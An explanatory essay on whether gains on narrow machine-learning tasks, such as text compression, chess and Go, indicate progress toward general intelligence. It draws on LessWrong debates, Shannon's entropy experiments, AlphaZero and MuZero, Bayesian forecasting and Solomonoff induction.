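# Does success on narrow machine-learning tasks show progress toward general intelligence?

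## What is the dispute about?

Researchers and forecasters have disagreed for decades about how much progress toward general intelligence a better score on a narrow machine-learning task shows. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. It has advanced fastest on narrow tasks, such as playing chess or labelling images, which have fixed inputs, outputs and measures of success. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The field has no agreed measure of it, so researchers and forecasters often watch a proxy task, a well-defined task whose score they use to measure progress toward the larger, ill-defined goal.

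Predicting text is one proxy task with a serious theoretical case behind it. It is the same task as compressing text, which means encoding it in fewer bits from which a program can restore it exactly.

### The argument over compression

Around 2010, the dispute appeared in nearly pure form on LessWrong, a web forum whose members write about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. In *Which are the useful areas of AI study*, a student about to begin a doctorate in computer science asked the forum what to work on. A commenter, Tim Tyler, replied, "Compression, compression, compression!" A machine that acts sensibly has to predict the results of its actions, and Tyler thought that engineers could build this predicting part separately. He left other parts for later, including how the machine should search through its possible actions and what values it should have. He still considered sequence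 prediction the "number 1 driving problem". It gave researchers an easy way to measure progress, and a good compressor looked easier to build than a thinking machine.

Tyler's critic in the thread accepted that a program able to compress anything compressible would need general intelligence, but objected, "It is not clear to me that what we are measuring is progress." The critic argued that a program with a very detailed grasp of the general patterns of English would compress a textbook almost as well as one that also understood the subject. The critic's other example was Huffman coding, a 1952 method that gives short codes to common symbols and long codes to rare ones. It shrinks files a good deal but, in the critic's view, brings no one closer to a thinking machine. Tyler answered that better methods had replaced Huffman's, and pointed to Alexander Ratushnyak's work for the Hutter Prize,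 a contest to compress an extract of Wikipedia. When the critic asked which of Ratushnyak's techniques taught anything useful for general intelligence, Tyler said that was beyond the scope of a comment.

Tyler then narrowed his claim to a compressor that is already part of an advanced machine and does most of its forecasting. He argued that improving this compressor would let the machine predict more and act better. The critic moved somewhat closer to his view, and Tyler conceded that building on the large body of existing compression software might not be the most direct way to the goal.

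Another LessWrong argument of the period began over whether engineers would design an AI before anyone could copy a human brain into software. Tyler said there that compression is to brains what lift is to wings. One commenter made the opposing case more precisely than the critic in the student's thread had. Grammatical sentences are more predictable than random lists of words, and sentences that make sense are more predictable still, so a program that compressed Wikipedia as far as possible would have to know English and understand much of the content. The ideal compressor would therefore have to be intelligent, but the commenter argued that one program could score better than another in the contest without being more intelligent. The programs of the day did not even capture all of grammar, since a text could match every statistical pattern they used and still be ungrammatical. The commenter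 also saw no reason to expect such methods to scale up to the ideal.

That last doubt has held up only in part. Language models learn by predicting text, and they now write grammatical, sensible prose, which few people in 2010 expected prediction to achieve. But they are very different programs from the compressors the commenter had in mind. The point about contest scores is a logical one, and its validity doesn't depend on these results.

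### Why prediction and compression are the same task

A compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to symbols to which it assigns higher probabilities. The ideal code length for a symbol with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 needs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 needs 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Suppose a file contains only four symbols, with A making up half of it, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. A compressor that knew nothing about these frequencies would spend 2 bits on every symbol. The codes 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D bring the average down:

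(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

A thousand symbols then take about 1,750 bits instead of 2,000. This is a Huffman code, and it illustrates the critic's point, because counting the symbols was enough to make the file an eighth smaller. A compressor that predicted the frequencies backwards, giving D the one-bit code and A a three-bit code, would use 2.625 bits per symbol and make the file bigger.

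Stronger compressors base each symbol's probability on the symbols before it. In English, "u" is nearly certain after "q", so it should take almost no space, but a code that gives each symbol a whole number of bits needs at least one bit for it. Arithmetic coding avoids this limit by representing the whole message as an interval between 0 and 1. It shrinks the interval in proportion to each symbol's probability and stores just enough digits to identify the final interval. If X has probability 2/3 and Y has 1/3, the message XXX ends with an interval 8/27 wide, which takes 2 bits to specify, while YYY ends with an interval 1/27 wide, which takes 5. To restore the text, the program runs the same predictor on the symbols it has recovered so far, gets the same probabilities, and uses them to read the next symbol.

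Prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what came next; lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits per symbol needed to compress the data using the model, apart from a tiny overhead for the whole message. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding an "e" to a file would lengthen its compressed form by 1 bit and adding an "x" would lengthen it by 7, the compressor is in effect giving "e" a probability of 1/2 and "x" a probability of 1/128.

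Nobody in the dispute contests any of this. Alkjash, in *Prediction = Compression [Transcript]*, presented the equivalence to LessWrong's readers as mathematics, and it is no more than that. One objection is that people read and translate well but cannot compress a page of text. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* answers that compression is much harder than language modelling for humans but only slightly harder for computers. That seems right, because a reader knows at once that "roses are red" is likelier than the same words in a jumble, but a compression program must calculate exactly how much likelier, and must get the same number again when it restores the file.

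### Three claims

The LessWrong exchanges, and much of the later argument about AI progress, conflate three claims. The first is that perfect performance on the proxy task would require general intelligence. The second is that each gain on the proxy task is a gain in general intelligence. The third is that continuing to improve on the proxy task with present methods will lead to general intelligence. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next.

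Tyler's critics granted the claim about perfect compression, or something close to it. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, had argued for it more formally. He held that optimal text compression is a harder problem than passing Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Mahoney concluded that the compression ratio on a standard body of text could serve as an objective, quantitative test for AI. This conclusion goes a little beyond the premise. If optimal compression requires intelligence, then a program that reached the optimum would have passed a test, but it doesn't follow that a program halfway there is halfway intelligent.

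A model can get much better at predicting text without getting better at solving problems, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a textbook has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), including 50 exercises whose one-token answers a model can predict well only by solving the exercises. If one model learns to solve them, and so raises the probability it gives each correct answer from 1/8 to 1/2, its total prediction loss falls by 2 bits per answer, or 100 bits. If another model learns nothing about the subject but gets slightly better at guessing punctuation and stock phrases, lowering its loss by an average of 0.01 bits per token, its total loss falls by 1,000 bits, ten times as much. Perfect prediction would still require solving the exercises, but a larger drop in loss doesn't always mean more progress toward solving them.

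Even if the claim about increments is true, and every fall in prediction loss brings some general intelligence, the claim about the route could still be false, because the falls might shrink. If loss starts at 2 bits per token and successive improvements reduce it by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, halving each time, it will never get below 1 bit. If general intelligence required a loss of 0.9, this method would never reach it, although each step was a real advance.

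The claim about the route could also be true while the claim about increments is false for most of the way. Early gains might come almost wholly from spelling, grammar and common phrases, and bring no general intelligence. Once a learner has used up those savings, the only ones left may require understanding, and a method strong enough to keep improving would then have to acquire it. This is probably the best version of Tyler's position, but it implies that the score would fall smoothly throughout, so anyone watching it could not tell when the understanding began.

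Tyler repaired the argument differently, by supposing that the compressor already does the forecasting inside an advanced machine. This made the claim about increments much more plausible, since better foresight clearly helps such a machine. But he had to assume the rest of the machine, and the contest programs he offered as evidence of progress were not part of one.

### Exchanging one problem for another

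In the argument about brain copying, one participant compared the compression programme to a game from Tolstoy's childhood, meaning that it substituted wishful thinking for thought about the problem. Tolstoy's eldest brother told the younger children that their wishes would come true if they met certain conditions, one of which was to stand in a corner without thinking of a white bear. Researchers were likewise supposed to work on mundane compression, avoid thinking about general intelligence, and find at the end that they had it. Another participant asked whether the comparison was meant this way or as a description of steady progress in small steps, taken to avoid being overwhelmed.

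The dispute is about problem substitution, in which people work on and measure a well-defined problem in place of an open one, then treat progress on the first as progress on the second. Working on and measuring the narrower problem is ordinary science, and people often solve large problems by breaking them into parts. Any mistake lies in the inference from one problem to the other. For example, a programmer can correctly report that a chess program has become stronger, but an observer who concludes that machines have come closer to general intelligence needs a further argument.

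People make a similar exchange, which psychologists call attribute substitution, when they answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. Asked how common plane crashes are, for instance, people tend to go by how easily they can recall one. In a research field, the exchange is slower and more open. Tyler gave reasons for preferring compression, so his critic could dispute them one by one, which nobody can do with a snap judgment. But after some years of work on the proxy task, researchers may forget why they chose it, and papers and headlines may present its score as a measure of the goal long after anyone last checked those reasons.

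### How training and scoring work

The dispute matters more now than in 2010 because the proxy tasks have become the training method. A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a stretch of text. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the writer used slightly more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. If the loss falls by one bit per token, the model gives the right token about twice the probability it did before, on a geometric average.

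The objective and the learner are easy to confuse. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, in this case prediction loss. The learner is everything that improves it: the architecture (the layout of the model's calculations), the training algorithm, and the assumptions that designers have built into them. An objective may fit on one line while the learner takes decades of research to develop, and Shane Legg, whose work Tyler cited, proved that very general predictors must be complex. The four-symbol code has the same objective as a large language model, but it only counts symbols.

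After training a model to predict the next token, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. This works most smoothly on checkable tasks, whose answers a program can grade reliably, such as sums or software with tests. Open-ended tasks, such as deciding what a laboratory should study next, have no such grader because no one has fixed the goal, steps or standard of success in advance.

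Developers then compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is a separate proxy from prediction loss, so someone might reasonably trust a broad benchmark and put little weight on prediction loss, or distrust both for different reasons.

### Why forecasters follow the score

A forecaster who wants to predict when general intelligence will arrive needs a quantity to extrapolate. They can plot the prediction loss or benchmark scores of past systems against the year or the computing power used, then extend the line.

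General intelligence has no comparable standard. Even in the LessWrong argument, the two sides defined the term differently. Tyler meant an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whether or not people cared about those environments. His opponent wanted a machine that did well in the settings where humans would use it, which are a tiny fraction of all the environments a computer could simulate. A test built on Tyler's definition could rank two machines in the opposite order from a test built on his opponent's.

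So the vertical axis of the forecaster's chart always shows a proxy. Suppose loss has fallen by 0.1 bits a year, from 2.0 to 1.5. If the trend continues, it will reach 1.0 in five years. To get a date for general intelligence from this trend, the forecaster must also know what loss a generally intelligent system would have, and have reason to think present methods can reach it. The claim about perfection provides neither, because it describes only the far end of the scale, and a machine might become generally intelligent well before reaching it. Any date therefore depends on the other two claims, the ones Tyler's critics doubted.

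## What did earlier successes in narrow tasks show?

Tyler's critics were repeating a doubt from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the "first-step fallacy". Researchers commit this fallacy when they treat a limited early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed, although a serious problem may arise later. Chess and Go are good cases for testing this doubt because machines now beat the best human players at both, and researchers know how the winning programs worked and which parts proved useful elsewhere.

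### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's term. He described the fallacy as the belief that the earliest programs lie on a continuum with true AI, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

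A monkey that climbs a tree does get a few metres closer to the moon. So a method can make progress, in a trivial sense, even if it can never reach the goal. But the comparison is convincing only because everyone knows that trees don't grow that tall, and nobody has the corresponding facts about AI. It explains how success on narrow tasks could fail to lead to general intelligence, but it can't show that a particular method has such a limit. Dreyfus needed a separate argument for that, and the obstacle he named was common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

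In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) repeated this criticism for the era of deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from large amounts of data. The first of her four fallacies that lead to overconfident forecasts is treating success on a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. People had described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue this way, then IBM's Watson, and then GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Mitchell also listed many failed forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, several car companies had promised self-driving cars by 2020.

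These failures are good evidence that enthusiasts set their dates too early. They are weaker evidence against a continuum from narrow tasks to general intelligence, because forecasters who underestimated its length would also have missed their dates.

### Puzzles that do not add up

Allen Newell, who worked with Simon on some of the first AI programs, had a related worry about experimental psychology. His paper *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972) listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions that they were trying to settle, such as nature versus nurture. Newell admired the individual experiments, but he doubted that thirty more years of them would add up to a science of the mind, even if they produced another hundred phenomena and another forty either-or questions.

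He thought part of the trouble was that people can do the same task by radically different methods. An experimenter who doesn't know which method a subject used can't interpret the result. Knowing the method is at least as necessary for interpreting a machine's chess score.

Newell exempted AI from his complaint. He saw "the ingredients of accumulation" there because new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. He suggested that psychologists take chess as a "super-task" and try to explain everything that goes into learning and playing it. He also suggested a single program that could perform many different tasks. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that he pursued this idea with an architecture called SOAR until his death in 1992.

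Chess programming, by contrast, had become more of a sport and a business than a science, according to a draft by John McCarthy (1989), who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. McCarthy liked the comparison and extended it in *AI as Sport* (1997), after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year. He compared the field to what genetics would be if geneticists had spent their efforts since 1910 on breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

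McCarthy described techniques that chess programmers had abandoned or neglected in their focus on competition. Early chess programs considered only the moves that looked promising. One Soviet program could also reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Programmers dropped both techniques as computers got faster, partly because the early programs sometimes discarded good moves. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each part somewhat separately, but the tournament programs considered only the whole board. McCarthy thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, but programs of the existing type would be unable to search deeply.

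The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* Computer chess produced hundreds of papers and thousands of programs but few fundamental theoretical insights, and researchers pursued the search technique that won tournaments instead of work that might have generalised better. This is a well-documented case of harmful problem substitution, in which researchers took up chess to learn about thinking but measured wins, and so discarded techniques that would have taught them more.

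### What the winning programs contained

Deep Blue and similar programs look ahead, assuming that each player will choose the best move available. Suppose move A allows the opponent two replies, one leaving the player a pawn ahead and the other three pawns ahead. The opponent will choose the first, so A is worth one pawn. If the first reply to move B leaves the player two pawns behind, the program can reject B without looking at the other replies, a shortcut known as alpha-beta pruning. Where the search stops, the program evaluates the position by adding up weighted scores for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Human experts devised these features, and programmers carefully tuned their weights.

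The strongest programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, used the same kind of search as chess programs, but adapting it to a new game took a lot of human effort. It was also poorly suited to Go, where a player can have up to 361 moves to choose from.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players by a different method, and its successors dropped most of the parts specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which uses a neural network instead of features designed by experts. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each move and estimates the final result. A search then uses these numbers to explore the most likely continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game, training adjusts the network to bring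 its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network better choices to learn from.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and used nearly identical settings for all three. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the champion chess program Stockfish and eight to the champion shogi program Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero thus brought back one of the abilities that McCarthy missed, concentrating on promising moves, but it learned this ability instead of having it programmed in. McCarthy had called dividing the board into parts "absolutely necessary for Go", but nobody gave AlphaZero a procedure for doing this. Either he was wrong or the network learned something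 equivalent.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned to play without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it kept AlphaZero's search and cycle of improvement but learned its own model of each game. The model predicts only what the search needs, which is the immediate reward, the move to play and the likely outcome. It doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists later work that used MuZero for rate control in video compression, which means deciding how many bits to use for each part of a video.

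Researchers had reused the learning algorithm but not the trained players. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game from a random start, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Each finished player was about as narrow as Deep Blue. The learning algorithm was much more general than Deep Blue's, but it still needed a clear reward and a vast amount of practice. Even a version of MuZero designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

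In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubted that self-play was the general recipe AlphaZero's success had made it seem. He argued that the self-play in evolution and in children's games is much richer than a program playing a board game against a copy of itself, and that one useful instance of a broad idea doesn't give researchers most of the idea's power.

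### The opposite mistake

Sceptics have instead inferred the limits of machines from the limits of current methods. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types. He argued that two of them depended on human ways of handling information, such as tolerating ambiguity, that no one could program into a digital computer. He thought significant progress on these two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype.

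The AI researcher Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that Dreyfus repeatedly treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. Papert also thought Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was completely muddled. Deep Blue's win contradicted Dreyfus on chess. Language models, which run on digital computers, now handle a good deal of ambiguity too. Dreyfus was right that the programs of 1965 would fall short, but what researchers needed was a different sort of program.

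People in the field have made the same mistake over much shorter periods. After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. He admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that it took only one year.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) collected forecasts that failed because forecasters expected future systems to resemble current ones. In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that a computer's abilities ultimately depend on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency, but neural networks went on to do many tasks for which nobody had written the rules. Later in the decade, when the leading systems learned from labelled examples, many economists came to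 think of AI as a source of cheap prediction. Many expectations based on that view proved wrong when systems began to generate text and images. The description was not exactly false, since language models learn by predicting text, but people underestimated how many things prediction could be used for.

Erdil's most telling example is a 2016 table by Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. It included none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics. Ng was a deep-learning pioneer and an optimist, so he did not leave them out because of hostility to AI.

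Erdil accepted that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that machines can already do to some extent, but he objected to using it for tasks they can't yet do at all. He applied this objection to a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that automation would cut their cost by about 15%, which multiply to about 0.7%. Erdil thought this figure was reasonable for a slightly better language model, but not for systems that would acquire new abilities. The ten years are not over, so the estimate can't yet count as another failed forecast.

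Critics of Mitchell thought she had underrated how much carries over from narrow work. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* argued that solving chess had given researchers techniques for a whole class of similar problems, and that this was how DeepMind got from AlphaGo to MuZero so quickly. The review is right that techniques can be reused, but the successful method went from Go to chess, where it replaced Deep Blue's. The reviewer also guessed that GPT-3 had 1% of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%, which would put GPT-3 two orders of magnitude from general intelligence and three from the chess program. But these figures were invented, and measuring general intelligence as a percentage assumes the continuum that Mitchell disputed. The reviewer still agreed that the first-step fallacy was real, because researchers tend to fit their methods to their chosen tasks and then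 forget to expect diminishing returns.

Another reader objected more strongly that GPT-3 was capable of few-shot learning. Given a few examples of a task in its input, it could often do the task without further training. AlphaZero could not do this. Dealing with unfamiliar tasks is part of general intelligence, so few-shot learning is much better evidence against Mitchell's view than another win at a board game would be. The reader conceded that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with very little.

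Mitchell had also argued that people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines, and that chess and Go were easier than they looked. The same reader replied that mathematics and physics might then be easier than they look too. Someone else answered that board games are finite while mathematics and physics are open-ended. That difference is real, but Erdil still listed mathematics among the abilities that stood out by 2025.

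### How far one success should move a forecast

Both mistakes come from misjudging how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% credence that general AI is near. She thinks that a machine would have a 0.9 probability of winning at chess by now if general AI were near, and only 0.1 if it were far off. When a machine wins, she multiplies each credence by the probability of the win:

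near: 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09  
far: 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09

The two products are equal, so her credence that general AI is near rises to 50%.

Now suppose she finds that chess needs much less intelligence than she had assumed, and that a win had a probability of 0.6 even if general AI was far off. The second product becomes 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54, and her credence rises only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. The ratio between the two probabilities of a win has fallen from 9 to 1.5. At a ratio of 1, the win would not change her credence.

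Benson-Tilsen, writing about language models, called this second adjustment the "missing update". He agreed that the models' behaviour should persuade people that researchers had invented something surprisingly general, but he said people should also conclude that the behaviour needed less general intelligence than they had thought. His demanding standard for general AI was a system that could change the world as humanity has, by working out how to work things out. He gave such a system a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and a median date of about 2075, and he presented these numbers as little more than guesses.

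Anyone could use the missing update to explain away any success, so it needs separate evidence. The best evidence is usually the method behind the success, for the reason Newell gave. A forecaster could allow for this before the match by separating wins that depend on machinery built for chess from wins that come from a general learning method. The table does this with made-up probabilities and the same starting credence of 10%.

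| What the forecaster learns | Probability if general AI is near | Probability if it is far | New credence that it is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine won, method unknown | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% |
| It won with machinery built for chess | 0.30 | 0.09 | 27% |
| It won with a general learning method | 0.60 | 0.01 | 87% |

On these figures, she should have lowered her credence from 50% to 27% when she learned how Deep Blue worked, which is still well above her starting credence. AlphaZero would fit the last row better, although 87% is surely too high for a program that had to learn each game from scratch. Her 0.01 was probably the mistake, since a learner can be general across board games and still be far from general intelligence.

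### When the goalposts move

According to Ensmenger, the mathematician Claude Shannon predicted in 1950 that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to restrict their concept of thinking. Many people restricted the concept. Even IBM stated on its web pages for the Kasparov matches that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Korf (1997) called this statement inaccurate and an example of a widespread habit that harmed the field.

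Some of these restrictions were reasonable. McDermott thought Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent, because it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. A machine could overcome this objection by doing more things. He rejected the popular complaint that Deep Blue merely searched blindly through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not intelligent in themselves, and that the brain's neurons would look just as blind. The complaint would therefore apply to any machine, whatever it could do, and to people too.

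A critic can fairly decline to count a success as progress toward general intelligence if he can point to something learned about the task or the method, and accepts what follows from it. A critic who had said that only a truly intelligent machine could beat Kasparov could honestly respond to Deep Blue either by crediting the machine with more intelligence or by admitting that he had misjudged chess. If he admitted misjudging chess, he should also have been less confident about the next task he said required true intelligence. A critic who names a new task each time with the same certainty is moving the goalposts.

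With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a failure to win at chess would have lowered the forecaster's credence that general AI was near from 10% to about 3%. Sceptics who would have treated a failure as evidence that general AI was far off must therefore treat a win as at least some evidence that it is near.

Small updates also add up. If each success multiplies the odds by 1.5, six independent successes raise a 10% credence to about 56%. AlphaZero's wins at chess, shogi and Go were not independent, because a method that worked for one of these games was likely to work for the others. Successes at very different tasks, by different methods, are closer to independent. A sceptic who dismisses each as negligible without adding them together will underestimate how much has changed.

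## Would perfect text prediction require general intelligence?

The claim that perfect text prediction would require general intelligence rests on the breadth of what people write about. They write about almost everything they think about, including chess, and a program that predicted all text perfectly would have to work out whatever the text depends on. This breadth also makes success at predicting text harder to discount than a win at chess, which a sceptic could discount by deciding that chess takes less intelligence than people had assumed.

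A perfect text predictor gives each possible continuation its true probability. It still cannot always predict the next words correctly, because nobody can know whether a stranger's letter will end with "Yours sincerely" or "Best wishes". Its average loss equals the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that no predictor can remove.

### How predictable is English?

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated this entropy by using people as predictors. In one experiment, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one symbol at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space, and learned the right answer after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 symbols correctly (69%) and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

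Shannon pointed out that a page showing only the corrections, with dashes for the correct guesses, still contained all the information in the passage. An identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses and could therefore fill in the dashes. This procedure compresses text by using a person as the predictor.

In another version, the person kept guessing until right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. These counts put limits on the entropy. Suppose a guesser needs one guess half the time, two guesses a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time and four an eighth of the time. The symbols in the four-letter file described earlier had the same frequencies, so 1.75 bits per letter are enough to record the guesses, and the entropy can't be higher. It could be lower, because some letters may be much easier to guess than others. The same counts would arise if a quarter of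 the letters were certain, a quarter were equally likely to be either of two letters, and half were equally likely to be any of four. These three groups need 0, 1 and 2 bits per letter, an average of 1.25. Shannon proved that the entropy can't be lower than this if the guesser always names the likeliest remaining letter.

For real English, Shannon used passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Letter frequencies alone leave about 4 bits of uncertainty per symbol. When the guesser knew the previous 100 letters, their first guess at the next one was right 80 times in 100. Shannon calculated an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per symbol in this case.

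This wide range comes from very little data. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, noted that Shannon had used only one subject, and repeated the experiment online with many more people. A language model from 1996 had already reached 1.22 bits per character, and *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* said the uncertainty over whether machines had caught up with humans came from the human benchmark rather than the models.

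Shannon's results also suggested that context beyond about 100 letters would help little. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports the same guessing game played by language models. In many texts, the models' predictions were still improving at about 10,000 characters of context. Some words therefore depend on what the writer said several pages earlier, and predicting them may take more than knowing common phrases.

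### The culprit's name

Suppose a detective novel ends with the words "and the murderer was", followed by a name. Earlier chapters establish that the murderer was left-handed and was in the house at nine o'clock. Ash and Cole are left-handed, but Birch is not. Birch and Cole arrived at eight, and Ash's train got in at ten, so the murderer must be Cole.

A prediction based only on the three names gives each a probability of 1/3, so the loss on the right name, Cole, is 1.58 bits. A predictor that also uses the habits of the genre might give Cole 1/2, which reduces the loss to 1 bit. A predictor that solves the murder might give Cole 0.99, allowing for a trick ending, which reduces the loss to 0.014 bits.

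Word patterns alone aren't enough to predict the murderer's name. If the author had swapped the arrival times of Ash and Cole, nearly every word in the book would be the same, but the murderer would be Ash. A program that predicts the right name in both versions, and in new novels with different clues, must somehow compute the culprit from the clues, though its method need not resemble a detective's reasoning.

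Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who funds the Hutter Prize, makes a similar point with real text in the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. He removed twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML, two document formats. Someone who knows no English could fill in a few by copying words from similar positions nearby. But a reader has to understand counting to fill in "two" before a list of two types, and has to know the subject to fill in "SGML", the name of a related format.

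Text also contains diagnoses after lists of symptoms, results after descriptions of experiments, and answers after exam questions. Predicting text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a writer can easily multiply two large primes and print the product before the factors. To predict the factors, a program would have to work them out from the product, and nobody knows how to do this quickly on an ordinary computer when the primes are large enough. A perfect predictor would therefore have to solve almost every kind of problem whose answer appears in text, including some that people can't solve.

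### A predictor for every pattern

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a single method that could in theory approach perfect prediction without anyone tailoring it to each kind of text. The method, called Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that might have produced the data. It gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts with a weighted mixture of the rest.

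Suppose there are only two programs. One is 3 bits long and prints 010101 endlessly, and the other is 5 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. After the data 0101, both programs still fit, and the mixture assigns a probability of 0.8 to the next symbol being 0. If the next symbol is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the mixture makes no more mistakes.

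Real text involves chance, so the general version mixes programs that compute probabilities. Call the true source *μ*, and let *K*(*μ*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The mixture *M* contains this program with weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), and the other programs can only add to the total. So for any text *x*:

*M*(*x*) ≥ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *μ*(*x*)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives:

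log₂(1/*M*(*x*)) ≤ log₂(1/*μ*(*x*)) + *K*(*μ*)

The left side is the mixture's total loss on the text. The first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that knew the true source from the start. The mixture's total excess loss, and therefore its expected excess loss, is at most *K*(*μ*) bits, however long the text is. If the source's program is a million bits long, the average excess over a billion letters is at most 0.001 bits per letter.

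The guarantee holds even if the true source isn't computable. A LessWrong post, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, explains that no computable predictor, including a human, if humans are computable, can beat the mixture's total score by more than a constant. This is because every computable predictor is itself one of the programs in the mixture.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can tell in general which other programs will eventually produce more output and which will run forever without producing any. Computable approximations exist, but Legg's theorem limits how simple a powerful one can be. The constant in the bound, *K*(*μ*), may also be enormous. If the true source of human writing is human society and the world it lives in, *K*(*μ*) might exceed the number of bits in everything people have ever written, and the bound would then be no help with any existing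 text. Solomonoff's result shows that general prediction is a coherent ideal, without showing that a machine could get close to it with the available text.

### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction makes predictions but takes no actions. Legg and Hutter added actions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which gives a formula for intelligence in the sense Tyler used, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent's score is:

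Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here, *π* is the agent, *μ* now stands for an environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every computable environment, so this standard is stricter than doing well across a very wide range of tasks.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict what would follow from each possible plan, then takes the first step of the best one. Better prediction therefore contributes directly to intelligence. According to the course notes *Timelines discussion Universal Induction and AIXI*, DeepMind's early bet was arguably that compression and sequential decision making would be enough for general intelligence.

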